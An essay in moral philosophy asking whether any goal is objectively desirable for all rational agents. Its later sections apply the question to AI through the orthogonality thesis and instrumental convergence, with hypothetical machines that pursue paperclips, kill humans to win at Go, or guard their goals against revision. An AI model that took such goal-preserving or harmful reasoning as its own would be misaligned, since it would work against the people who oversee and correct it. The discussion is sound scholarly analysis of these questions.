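| One agent | Hobbes | A bare fact that something is good for one person |
| Every member of a community | Benedict | Duties that the universe assigns to each caste |
| Every possible rational agent | Korsgaard's Intersubjectivism; Firth; Michael Smith | Korsgaard's Objective Realism; Moore; Ross |

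Few philosophers defend the position in the top right-hand cell. Korsgaard thinks Moore found the idea incoherent, and she says only that it doesn't tempt her. A goal that is objectively desirable for every agent, if there is one, belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. Showing that every rational agent has reason to adopt a goal places it in the bottom row, but doesn't establish which column it belongs in.

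Reaching the bottom row is also harder than it looks, because two weaker claims resemble it. "For every agent there is some goal worth having" does not imply "there is some goal worth having for every agent", any more than everybody's having a mother implies that someone is everybody's mother. The other weaker claim comes from a distinction that Korsgaard takes from Thomas Nagel:

- For every x, x has reason to promote x's happiness.
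- For every x and every y, x has reason to promote y's happiness.

Both claims hold for everyone, and people might summarise either as "happiness is desirable for all". But only the second gives us a common goal. The first gives each of us a different goal, and these goals may conflict.

### Banknotes

On the evening of 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes had been legal tender only because an authority that people recognised had said so, and they lost that status for the same kind of reason, without any physical change to the paper.

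Which notes are legal tender depends entirely on people, but it is still a matter of fact. Anybody who doubted the announcement could check it. If the news had not reached some village by morning, everyone there could have gone on trading with the old notes, agreeing that they were legal tender, and all of them would have been mistaken. Such facts can also bind people against their will. A man who owes his landlord 5,000 rupees can't cancel the debt by deciding that money means nothing to him.

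A goal that is only intersubjectively desirable need not be a matter of opinion. A group of climbers, or a village trying to keep its language alive, could have a shared goal that a careless member fails to appreciate, and the others could show her that she was neglecting it.

But money binds only the people who take part in the practice of using it. A castaway with valid banknotes has some reason to burn them for warmth, and the villagers' neighbours may have no reason to learn the dying language. People inside a practice can also ask whether it is a good one. To show that everyone has reason to share a goal, an Intersubjectivist needs a practice that nobody can leave, or a procedure whose results apply to people whether or not they have joined a practice.

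### Three procedures and a broken promise

Suppose Maya has promised to drive her neighbour Tom to the airport, but on the morning of his flight she breaks her promise because someone offers her £20 to walk a dog. Most people would say she acted wrongly. Jürgen Habermas, T. M. Scanlon and Roderick Firth each describe a procedure that would make that judgement true.

Immanuel Kant asked each person to test moral rules alone, by considering whether everyone could follow them. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that nobody can reliably imagine how a rule looks from everyone else's perspective, so the people concerned have to debate it together. According to his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse. Such a discourse excludes nobody who could contribute and gives everyone an equal chance to speak. Participants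 must mean what they say and respond only to reasons, not pressure. For moral norms, he adds that everyone must be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if people generally followed the norm.

Consider a norm that lets people break promises whenever they would gain a little by it. If people generally followed it, Tom could not rely on a lift, and neither could anyone else. Maya would be £20 better off now and then, but she couldn't trust anyone's promises either. It is hard to see how everyone could accept this, whereas they could probably accept a norm that requires people to keep their promises except in emergencies. If so, Maya violated a valid norm. (This is only a prediction, and an individual working alone is just the person whose predictions Habermas distrusts.)

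Habermas thinks the rightness of a norm is analogous to truth but not the same as it. If everyone agrees after a full discussion that Tom's plane left at nine, this is a good sign that it did, but their agreement doesn't make it true. When they agree on a norm, he says, the agreement itself helps to make the norm valid. In both cases, anyone who makes a claim must be ready to defend it with reasons to anyone who challenges it. Gil Martín (2022), in *El estatuto de la verdad moral en la ética del discurso*, describes how Habermas later reworked this analogy as part of a defence of constructivism against moral realism.

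The philosopher Scanlon proposed his procedure in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, roughly, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We compare the objections that people in different positions would have to each principle. Someone in Tom's position has a strong objection to a principle that permits Maya's conduct, because it would deprive him of the assurance he wanted from a promise. Someone in Maya's position can object to a stricter principle only on the grounds that it would occasionally cost her £20. So Tom can reasonably reject the lax principle, but Maya can't reasonably reject the strict one, and if she rejects it anyway, her refusal doesn't count. Scanlon weighs objections one person at a time, so a thousand people who would each gain £20 don't have a stronger objection together than one of them has alone.

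Tom's objection also explains why Korsgaard thinks that reasons of this kind are shared. Tom is entitled to complain if Maya ignores her reason to keep her promise. If that reason belonged only to her, like a reason to climb Kilimanjaro that comes from her own ambitions, he might think her foolish for ignoring it, but he would have no right to complain.

Under Firth's 1952 procedure, which involves no discussion, an act is wrong if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. Campbell (2018) reports in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* that this observer is omniscient, "omnipercipient" (able to imagine everything vividly), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human. She would know what the £20 meant to Maya and could imagine Tom's panic as his taxi app found no drivers. Since she has no ties to either of them, she would presumably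 disapprove of what Maya did.

Sayre-McCord counts Firth's theory as subjectivist because it makes moral truth depend on an individual's reactions. But Firth requires that *any* ideal observer would react in the same way, so the theory is also intersubjective in the sense that it rests on attitudes several subjects could share. Moral truth also doesn't vary with the speaker on this theory. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth can therefore explain how people from different communities genuinely disagree, which is hard to explain if each of them is describing her own attitudes.

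The verdict may depend on which qualities we give the observer. Firth left out love and compassion because he thought they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Campbell disagrees and makes benevolence central. His observer cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures, which leads Campbell to a form of utilitarianism. Suppose the airline had already cancelled Tom's flight, so he slept in and never learned that Maya hadn't come. An observer who cared only about welfare would not object to her taking the £20 if it had no further effects. Many people would still think she had let Tom down, and a human observer of Firth's kind might agree with them.

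The three procedures also differ in how much they could establish about goals. Scanlon offers an account of what people owe one another, and does not claim to cover everything worth wanting. Habermas separates norms that are equally in everyone's interest from questions about the good life, on which he expects people in modern societies to go on disagreeing. So even if his procedure works, it may produce rules for living together but no terminal goal. Firth's procedure is easier to extend, since an observer can react to goals as well as acts, but we would then need to show that everyone has reason to pursue what the observer approves of.

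### Who gets a say?

Any procedure that depends on a group needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. Habermas wants a discussion that excludes no one who can speak, act and make a relevant contribution. Lobsters and babies don't meet this condition. Stojanov argues that discourse ethics has to include children, and include them as children, but that this requires expanding and correcting Habermas's approach somewhat.

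If trustees are appointed to speak for those who can't speak for themselves, someone still has to decide who gets a trustee, and how much a lobster's interest in not being boiled should count against a diner's wish to eat it. If the people already in the discussion decide, those they leave out have had no say. If lobsters count regardless of what the participants decide, then at least one moral truth doesn't depend on the discussion.

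Intersubjectivists can answer that a community's own standards may require it to admit outsiders. Wilson (2014), in *The Rights We Share*, retells a story that the legal theorist Brian Slattery took from Robert Coles. A white teenager at a newly integrated school in the American South joined his friends in insulting and attacking black classmates. After a moment of spontaneous sympathy, he noticed that one of these classmates was brave, polite and dignified under abuse. His own community admired these qualities, so he extended its standards of equal concern to someone he had regarded as an outsider.

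This probably describes how many people do change their minds. But it worked because the community's standards mentioned courage and courtesy. If they had simply listed the families that counted, he could have admired his classmate and still found nothing in those standards that required him to stop. Korsgaard acknowledges a similar gap in her own argument. It shows what follows once I recognise somebody as a person, she says, but not why I must. (She has argued elsewhere that anyone who values anything at all is committed to valuing humanity.)

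Habermas tries to close the gap by finding a practice that nobody can leave. People can live without money but not without speaking to one another, and he thinks that anyone who argues seriously is already committed to including others and hearing them out. Yet a person can accept that everyone may join an argument without accepting that everyone has equal rights outside it. Habermas says that the rules of argument are not moral duties, and that deriving moral norms from them also requires some idea of what it is to justify a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he takes speech to be unavoidable only for agents like us, roughly the members of modern societies, and not as a matter of logic. An intelligent creature that lived alone and never needed to persuade anyone would not be committed to anything by the rules of argument. So his argument, if it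 succeeds, applies to a very large community but not to every possible rational agent.

### Could everyone be wrong?

If "good" means "approved by our society", then a society that approves of slavery can't be wrong about it, so its first abolitionist must be mistaken. One way intersubjectivists can avoid this, which Sayre-McCord describes, is to say that the true moral principles are those of the best coherent theory that would justify a community's practices as a whole. A particular practice can then be wrong because it fits badly with the rest. But this standard still reflects the community's own institutions, so a thoroughly and consistently cruel society might meet it.

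The other way is to appeal to what people would accept under better conditions. The Indian villagers with their worthless notes show that people can be unanimously wrong about an intersubjective fact, because the fact can depend on an agreement other than their own. In the same way, a whole society can be wrong about what its members would accept after a free and fair discussion. Habermas excludes internal coercion as well as threats, so if the slaves say they deserve to be slaves, this doesn't count if they say it out of fear or because they have never been able to think anything else.

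This works for every actual society, but not for the ideal one. Suppose that all human beings, fully informed and under no pressure, would agree that boiling lobsters alive is fine if it slightly improves the flavour. A robust realist can say that they would all be wrong. An Intersubjectivist must either accept their verdict or predict that they would never agree to this. That prediction may be correct, but if she makes it because informed people would see how bad the lobster's pain is, she is talking as if the badness explains their judgement rather than depends on it.

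I don't think this refutes Intersubjectivism. The realist can say that the ideal community would be wrong, but by hypothesis its members have already used every method of checking that we know of, so he can't tell them how to find out. His view makes desirability more objective but less recognisable. People who find it obvious that the lobster's pain would still be bad will think the added objectivity is worth that loss.

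### Which comes first?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about any of these procedures. Would ideal judges condemn what Maya did because it was wrong, or was it wrong because they would condemn it?

If they would condemn it because it was wrong, the procedure only detects wrongness, as limewater detects carbon dioxide. It would still be very useful for checking moral claims, but their truth would not depend on it, and the theory would no longer compete with objectivism.

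If leaving Tom on the pavement was wrong because the judges would condemn it, we can ask whether they had any reason to. If they had none, the verdict seems arbitrary, and leaving him there would have been admirable if the judges had happened to like it. If they did have a reason, such as that Tom was relying on her, that reason seems enough to make the act wrong without any judges. Ross, whom Sayre-McCord quotes, thought that people admire an action because it is good, not the other way round, and that it would be good even if nobody admired it.

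The claim that an act is wrong *if and only if* ideal judges would condemn it could be true whether wrongness is objective or intersubjective, so it does not settle which it is. Campbell therefore writes "if and only if and because" into his theory, which commits him to saying that moral claims are true because of the observer's response.

Defenders of this order can point out that a verdict may be well supported by reasons and still create something new. The fact that lead paint poisons children is a good reason to ban it, but only the ban makes it illegal. Likewise, Tom's reliance on Maya may be a reason for everyone to forbid what she did, while the fact that everyone would forbid it may be what makes it wrong. This reply shows that judges can create a moral status without being arbitrary. But poisoning children was bad before anyone banned the paint. An Intersubjectivist about *all* value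 needs a further procedure to explain why it was bad, and the same question then arises about that procedure.

Scanlon avoids the regress by stopping at reasons. He thinks there are truths about what people have reason to want and to object to, and that these don't depend on any agreement. In his procedure, he takes those reasons as given and works out from them which acts are wrong. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it means his procedure doesn't make anything worth wanting, so on the second question he belongs with the objectivists.

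Habermas answers that moral insight combines discovery with construction. People can find out through discussion whether a norm would be equally good for everyone, which may have been true before they met, and then give it authority by agreeing to it. This seems right about promising, which is partly a human invention. But his discourse principle refers only to norms that people *could* accept. If that is enough, the norm was already valid before the discussion, and it is unclear what actual agreement adds. If people must actually agree, very few norms are valid, since hardly anyone has held a discussion that meets his conditions.

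Supporters of an ideal observer can try to exclude repugnant verdicts, such as approval of cruelty, by making the observer benevolent. But they need a reason for choosing a benevolent observer over a spiteful one. If the reason is that benevolence is good, they have used a moral judgement to set up the standard for moral judgements.

A neater solution is to define the standard by how an ideal observer with our present psychology would react. Wrongness would then not change along with our feelings, so cruelty would still be wrong even if people came to enjoy it. But this gives our own psychology a special place, and Darwin's moral bees could do the same with theirs. Our claim that killing one's brothers is wrong and their claim that it is a duty could then both be true, because each would use moral terms in a different sense. Our standard would not give the bees a goal unless they had some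 reason to care how a human observer would react.

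## Is there a goal that every rational agent has reason to adopt?

John Stuart Mill thought that happiness was such a goal, and in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he offered a short proof. The only proof that an object is visible, he wrote, is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Likewise, the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people actually desire it. The rest of the proof goes roughly like this:

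1. Each person desires his own happiness.
2. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
3. So the general happiness is a good to all of them taken together.
4. Nobody desires anything else for its own sake, except as a part of happiness.
5. So happiness, and nothing else, is desirable as an end.

Moore objected in 1903 that "desirable" means what people ought to desire, not what they can desire. If Mill was offering a definition, the objection succeeds. But Mill called desire evidence of desirability, and he had already admitted that nobody can prove, in the ordinary sense, that something is an ultimate end. On a more charitable reading, desire is related to desirability as hearing is to sound. Hearing a sound doesn't make it real, since people sometimes hear ringing when nothing rings, but hearing is how we usually find out about sounds. It is hard to see how we could find out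 that something was worth wanting for its own sake if nobody who knew it well ever wanted it.

This makes the opening of Mill's proof reasonable but not strong. We trust our hearing because sounds cause it, but Mill gives no reason to think that people want happiness because it is worth wanting. Natural selection could have produced creatures that want happiness even if it were not worth wanting.

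Mill's step from each person's happiness to the general happiness is worse. Every bidder at an auction wants to win the painting, but it doesn't follow that the bidders, taken together, want everyone to win it. Mill explained in an 1868 letter that he only meant that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then their sum must be a good. Even if he was right about the sum, he had not given A a reason to pursue it rather than A's own happiness.

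### The point of view of the Universe

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed an axiom to fill this gap. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he claimed that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. He also thought it evident that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not merely at a part of it.

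Sidgwick compared this with prudence. A sensible person doesn't count a toothache as less bad merely because it will happen next year. She forms an idea of what is good for her over her whole life by comparing its moments, and Sidgwick thought we form an idea of universal good by comparing different lives.

If the axiom is true, everyone has reason to adopt the same goal. But suppose a man spends all his money on his own comfort. If he says that his comfort is good, Sidgwick can ask why it is better than his neighbours' equal comfort. But the man may say only that the comfort is his, and that he has reason to look after himself. Sidgwick admitted that he could not prove this man wrong, because the distinction between one person and another is real and may matter to what each has reason to do. He found the egoist's principle about as evident as his own, and concluded that practical reason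 contradicts itself whenever duty and self-interest conflict.

### A scratched finger and a bottle of petrol

Hume would have thought that both principles required too much of reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He was not defending selfishness, since he added that choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness is not contrary to reason either. He argued that something can be contrary to reason only if it misrepresents how things are, and that desires can't do this because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent anything. In his view, when we call a desire unreasonable, we mean that it rests on a false belief or that the person has chosen the wrong means to satisfy it.

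Hume's argument is weakest in its claim that only a misrepresentation can be contrary to reason. Intentions, like desires, don't represent anything, but a man who intends to be in both Leeds and Paris at noon is being irrational. So desires might also be open to rational criticism. Hume's opponents still have to say what standard desires should meet, and consistency alone wouldn't rule out caring more about one's finger than about the world.

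Williams gave a more careful argument in his 1979 essay. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams says that he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he is motivated to. So reasons aren't just whatever a person's present desires and beliefs push him towards, and we have to correct his mistakes first. The harder case is Owen Wingrave, a character from Henry James. Owen comes from a line of soldiers and his family insist that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. The argument against his family is roughly this:

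1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist because of it.
2. He can do that only if it would motivate him.
3. Nothing he wants at present would lead him to enlist, so he would have to gain a new motive by coming to see that he has a reason.
4. If he could gain that motive by deliberating soundly from what he already cares about, the reason was connected with his existing motives after all.
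5. If he could not, then his family have not pointed to any mistake in his reasoning, and they are only trying to pressure him.

Williams concluded that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation connects it with something they already want. He was willing to call a man who mistreats his wife brutal, but he thought the man might have no reason to change.

Williams's critics object mainly to the last step of his argument. John McDowell suggested that people sometimes fail to see a reason because of how they grew up, and that only something like a conversion would let them see it. People often have to get used to a kind of music before they can hear what is good in it. This is possible, but conversions also lead people into cults, so we need some way to tell when a convert has learned something. In 1986, Korsgaard gave a different reply, accepting that reasons must be able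 to motivate people who are rational but pointing out that this doesn't tell us what rationality involves. If sound deliberation leads to the same goal from every possible starting point, every rational agent has reason to adopt it, and Williams's requirement is satisfied.

### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tried to show that there is such a route. Her argument turns on what she calls a practical identity, a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living. A psychiatrist refuses to gossip about a patient because that isn't something psychiatrists do, and she values being one. Being a friend, a citizen or a member of some religion can give people reasons in the same way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

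1. A human being can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it, so she can act only on what she takes to be a reason.
2. What she takes to be a reason depends on her practical identities.
3. She could give up any one of them, but if she had none, she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. She needs them because she is human, meaning an animal that reflects on what to do.
5. So if she treats anything as a reason, she must value her own humanity, which is the source of all her reasons.
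6. Other people's humanity has the same standing as hers, so she must value that too.

People can't easily escape this argument by claiming to have no principles. On Korsgaard's account, someone who follows whatever desire is strongest is treating that desire as a reason, and has to ask why it should count. Korsgaard also thinks that alien scientists would face problems like ours, since they would have asked themselves what they ought to believe. So the argument should apply to any agent that reflects, and she concludes that "Enlightenment morality is true."

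The step to valuing one's own humanity is doubtful, because something can confer a property without having it. A registrar can marry a couple without being married. Korsgaard's defenders can reply that value is different. If a woman thinks that her garden matters only because she cares about it, and also that she doesn't matter at all, it is puzzling why her caring should count for anything. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that caring about things makes them matter. But a gardener may instead think that her roses are worth growing whether or not she cares about them. Korsgaard, following Kant, has to reject this kind of realism before the regress can start, so the regress can't refute it.

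The step from valuing your own humanity to valuing other people's has the same gap as Mill's proof. Perhaps each of us must value our own humanity, but then each of us has something different to value. According to *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (Samuel, 2023), Korsgaard herself recognises that if reasons were essentially private, consistency would not force anyone to take other people's reasons into account. She therefore argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words. For example, if someone calls your name in the street, you can't easily treat it as mere noise.

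Samuel suspects that this approach would get morality wrong even if it worked. If you promise yourself to smile at strangers more and then scowl at one, he is involved in your broken promise, but you didn't owe him the smile. If your duty not to hurt him comes from what you must value in yourself, it looks too much like that promise. Samuel instead treats recognition by others as part of being an agent.

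### Why be an agent?

In 2006, Enoch raised the shmagency objection. Suppose that nobody counts as an agent unless she values humanity. A sceptic can then say that she is content to be a "shmagent", someone just like an agent but without whatever aim or commitment agency requires. She would be like someone who moves chess pieces without trying for checkmate. That person isn't really playing chess, but this gives her no reason to try for checkmate unless she already has a reason to play.

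*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan, 2025) describes similar criticisms. Paul Guyer argues that we can't derive an objective value from a commitment. If the argument is that you must do something to be a rational agent, he asks why you should care about being one, and he thinks Korsgaard will eventually have to assume that something is objectively valuable. Andrea Sangiovanni objects that Korsgaard conflates what we are doing when we value things with what makes them worth valuing.

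Luca Ferrero and others have replied to Enoch that nobody can opt out of agency as they can opt out of chess. Even deciding whether to go on being an agent is something only an agent can do, and a sceptic who demands a reason is already doing what agents do. Enoch answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to win it. If you woke up in a chess match that you couldn't leave, and even your complaints counted as moves, you could still wonder whether you had any reason to aim for checkmate.

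Enoch is right that we can't infer authority from inescapability. But the more serious problem is that the kind of agency nobody can escape is too thin to support the conclusion. Swindlers make plans, reflect on their motives and act for reasons, apparently without valuing the humanity of the people they swindle. If agency requires valuing other people, then swindlers show that it is quite possible to get through life as a shmagent. If it doesn't, then nothing about other people follows from being an agent. Samuel reports something like a consensus that no substantive requirement follows from an account of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. (He thinks that Korsgaard's real aim was to explain why moral reasons have a grip on us, and on that aim the objection is less damaging.)

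Erkan tries to rescue the argument by revising its conception of autonomy to "a weak substantive, relational view". Weakly substantive accounts of autonomy typically require an autonomous person to have certain attitudes, such as some trust in her own judgement, without dictating what she chooses. Erkan's main concern is paternalism, and such an account may well explain what is wrong with taking decisions away from a competent adult. It is less promising as a way to find a goal for every rational agent. Adding requirements to autonomy makes it easier to show that autonomous people value it, but also makes it easier for someone to be rational without being autonomous in that sense.

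### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit took the opposite approach and denied that reasons have to start from what an agent wants. His agony argument, from *On What Matters*, goes like this:

1. A man knows that tomorrow he will be in agony unless he does something about it. He has all the relevant facts and has thought about them as carefully as anyone could, but he has no desire to avoid the agony, and it won't frustrate anything else he wants.
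2. If all his reasons depend on what he wants now, or would want after ideal deliberation, he has no reason to avoid it.
3. But he does have a reason to avoid it.
4. So some reasons don't depend on what people want.

The natural reply is that the man will desperately want the agony to stop once it begins, and that this future desire gives him a reason today. Parfit answered that the man doesn't care about his future desires either, so if he ought to take them into account, he has a reason that doesn't depend on what he wants now. This answer works against Williams, but not against someone who thinks that reasons come from a person's desires at any time, including future ones.

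The argument depends on how obvious it is that the man has a reason. Kantymir explains that Parfit also thought everyone has a reason to avoid smoking, including people who don't care about living long. That claim is much easier to deny, so the argument is persuasive mostly because its example is agony.

Parfit's other famous example comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slightly unpleasant one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs and doesn't think Tuesdays are special in any other way. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and most readers agree.

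Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that the man seems irrational because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. The philosopher Richard Chappell summarises her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). If the man starts to mind the pain once Tuesday begins, then his Monday self schedules the operation and his Tuesday self tries to cancel it. This makes him more like two people with conflicting interests than like one person making a mistake. If he remains indifferent on Tuesday itself, like a monk who feels the heat of burning coals but is not distressed by it, then he hardly suffers, and his preference seems reasonable.

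Chappell replies that the monk-like man is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If you locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preference follows this change in how pain affects him, and the date is a coincidence. To test for genuine indifference, Chappell offers him a choice:

- On Tuesday, a machine will give him the experience of intense suffering, complete with the false belief that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
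- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

Chappell's case shows that Street's more sympathetic descriptions don't cover every case. But she can accept that somebody might choose the intense suffering and still ask what mistake he has made, since he knows what it will feel like and his preferences don't conflict. Street thinks that what matters to an agent depends on what that agent values, so on her view a fully coherent eccentric makes no mistake, however strange he seems to us. The two sides therefore still disagree about whether our strong sense that the man is irrational is evidence about his reasons or only a sign of how much we dislike agony.

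Street's position is harder to accept when an agent's values lead him to harm other people. Philosophers often discuss an ideally coherent Caligula, who knows all the facts and wants above all to torture people. Street has to say that he has no reason to stop. She can add that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, and that we may call what he does wrong, if moral reasons are distinct from what an agent has most reason to do. Korsgaard has to deny that he is coherent, so she has to find a contradiction in his outlook that he could discover by reflecting.

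Parfit can simply say that Caligula has a decisive reason to stop, but he then has to accept that an agent may have reasons he could never find by reasoning from what he cares about. We might be in the same position as Caligula. In a society where nobody cared about pain on future Tuesdays, people would find our fear of an operation next Tuesday irrational, and Parfit would have to tell them that their intuition, not ours, was mistaken.

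Even if the agony argument succeeds, it shows only that each agent has a reason to avoid their own agony. To show that everyone also has a reason to prevent other people's agony, we would need something like Sidgwick's axiom, or an argument from how pain feels.

### Clever agents with strange goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 article about artificial intelligence. It says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "More or less" allows for exceptions such as the goal of being stupid. A machine could be far cleverer than any human and want only to count grains of sand or make paperclips. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant roughly the ability to reason about means, so the thesis is that skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals an agent has. *Will artificial agents pursue power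 by default?* (2025) lists "the objective moral good" among the goals that intelligence does not guarantee.

It is tempting to conclude that no goal is objectively desirable, since a perfectly clever agent could be indifferent to it. But compare these two claims:

- For nearly any goal and any level of intelligence, there could be an agent with that goal and that intelligence.
- There is some goal that every possible rational agent has reason to adopt.

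The orthogonality thesis could be true even if there is a goal that every rational agent has reason to adopt, because the thesis is about which motives are possible, not which reasons exist. Suppose that everyone has reason to prevent agony, and that a highly intelligent machine makes paperclips and ignores the agony around it. The machine then has a reason that it doesn't respond to. Bostrom mentioned Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, but took no stand on whether the man is irrational, because he needed only the claim that such a man need not be unintelligent.

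Orthogonality implies that no goal is binding on everyone only if we add something like Williams's view of reasons. If a reason must connect with what an agent already wants, and a paperclip maker could deliberate perfectly without ever coming to care about agony, then it has no reason to prevent agony. The possibility of such agents is therefore important to anyone who accepts Williams's argument. Parfit would see them only as more agents who don't care about what matters.

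The orthogonality thesis is also modest in that it claims only that a clever agent with bizarre goals is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates this claim from stronger ones about which agents people are likely to build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis on the grounds that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This may well be true of evolved organisms, but it doesn't show that every possible intelligence must be like them. The values it would explain are also those that help organisms survive, and they need not be objectively worth having.

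### What would change a clever agent's mind?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who deny that a clever enough agent would adopt an objectively desirable goal, if there were one, are using "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But a machine that surpassed us in virtually every domain would have general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a machine whose goal is to win at Go. On the view they criticise, it can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important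 than winning at Go. They find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider both thoughts but might accept only one. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "more conducive to my goal", then it is false for this machine that anything is more important than winning. A paperclip maker would also normally keep its goal on reflection, because its only standard for judging whether another goal, such as protecting ecosystems, would be better is the number of paperclips. It might switch if a more powerful machine offered it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips to do so, but only for the sake of the paperclips.

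Häggström admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular, since it assumes that nothing except the agent's own goal could serve as the standard. If there are objective moral truths, perhaps one of them could. But he thinks that three things would have to hold before a clever agent was bound to change its goal:

- **Moral realism.** There is an objectively true morality.
- **Moral cognitivism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is. (Most philosophers use this term for the weaker view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false.)
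- **Moral internalism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act accordingly.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Without cognitivism, the agent might never learn the truth, and without internalism it might learn the truth and keep making paperclips. Stuart Armstrong suggested to him a possibility between the Tall Order and full orthogonality, in which reflection leads agents to one of several stable goals, depending on where they started.

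Müller and Cannon have a good point about reflection, since intelligence doesn't prevent an agent from thinking about its goals. But an agent could reason brilliantly about ethics by working out what follows from premises it doesn't accept, as an atheist scholar can with canon law. Müller and Cannon concede that an agent might have moral insight without moral motivation, but they ask for an argument that this is really possible. Häggström counts internalism among the contested assumptions, so the two sides return to the old dispute over whether anyone can sincerely judge an act wrong and remain unmoved.

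Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the claim that a rational agent will hold on to its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. Suppose a woman wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she gives up the goal on the first evening. She doesn't paint on the second day, but she no longer wants to, so she isn't neglecting a goal she has.

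A critic in the online discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that her mistake came earlier. When she decided to let the goal go, she still wanted the wall to be blue, and she knowingly did something that would prevent it. The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day, and can rewrite itself tonight so that it will want to bake cakes instead. There are two ways it might evaluate the next thirty days:

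- By tonight's goal, carrying on is worth 300 and rewriting itself is worth 0, because it will make no more paperclips.
- By whatever goal it will have on each day, ten cakes may count for as much as ten paperclips, so rewriting itself loses nothing.

The critic seems right about ordinary goals. Someone who wants a blue wall wants the wall to be blue, not merely to succeed at whatever she wants later. An agent that judged the future by its success at whatever goals it had then would be tempted to give itself the easiest ones. But even if Southan and colleagues are right, they have shown only that abandoning a goal need not be irrational. An agent that is free to stop making paperclips has no more reason to prevent agony than to bake cakes. In the same discussion, Southan agrees that a pure egoist might want to remain one even if moral realism is true.

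*Against Coercion* (2026) predicts, more hopefully, that if moral realism is true and a future machine is a genuine moral agent, it will align with the objective values whatever its designers want. If a genuine moral agent is defined as one that recognises moral truths and always acts on them, the prediction is trivially true, and we still need to know whether a clever machine would be such an agent. In the ordinary sense, human beings are genuine moral agents, and the same paper points out that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them, so being a moral agent in this sense would not guarantee alignment.

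Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants for the sake of argument that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. He argues that knowing these facts still doesn't settle what to do, whether the agent is a person or a machine. A man might know as a fact that he ought to give away half his income and still be deliberating about whether to do it. A robust realist can answer that he doesn't understand what "ought" means. But if part of understanding the word is being disposed to act on it, a clever agent could know every fact that the word describes and still not count as understanding it.

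## Is the badness of suffering an exception?

Someone who burns her hand on a stove seems to learn that the pain is bad by feeling it, without needing a theory of value. Parfit relied on this when he used agony to argue that some reasons don't depend on desires. Some philosophers who doubt that anything else is objectively desirable make an exception for an end to suffering. Hedonists go further and hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself.

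### A badness that people can feel

Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, worked out a bold version of this idea. (She now writes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette.) She thought that other realists had failed to explain what makes some things good or bad, and how anyone can know which things they are. Her answer to both questions is that badness is a quale, a felt quality of experience like the yellow look of a lemon. The theory goes roughly like this:

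1. All negative experiences, such as pain and sadness, share a felt quality that we can describe accurately only as badness.
2. We get our concept of intrinsic badness from feeling this quality.
3. So it is a conceptual truth that an experience with this quality is bad in itself.
4. Whether an experience has the quality doesn't depend on what anyone judges.

Pleasure and happiness share a quality of goodness in the same way.

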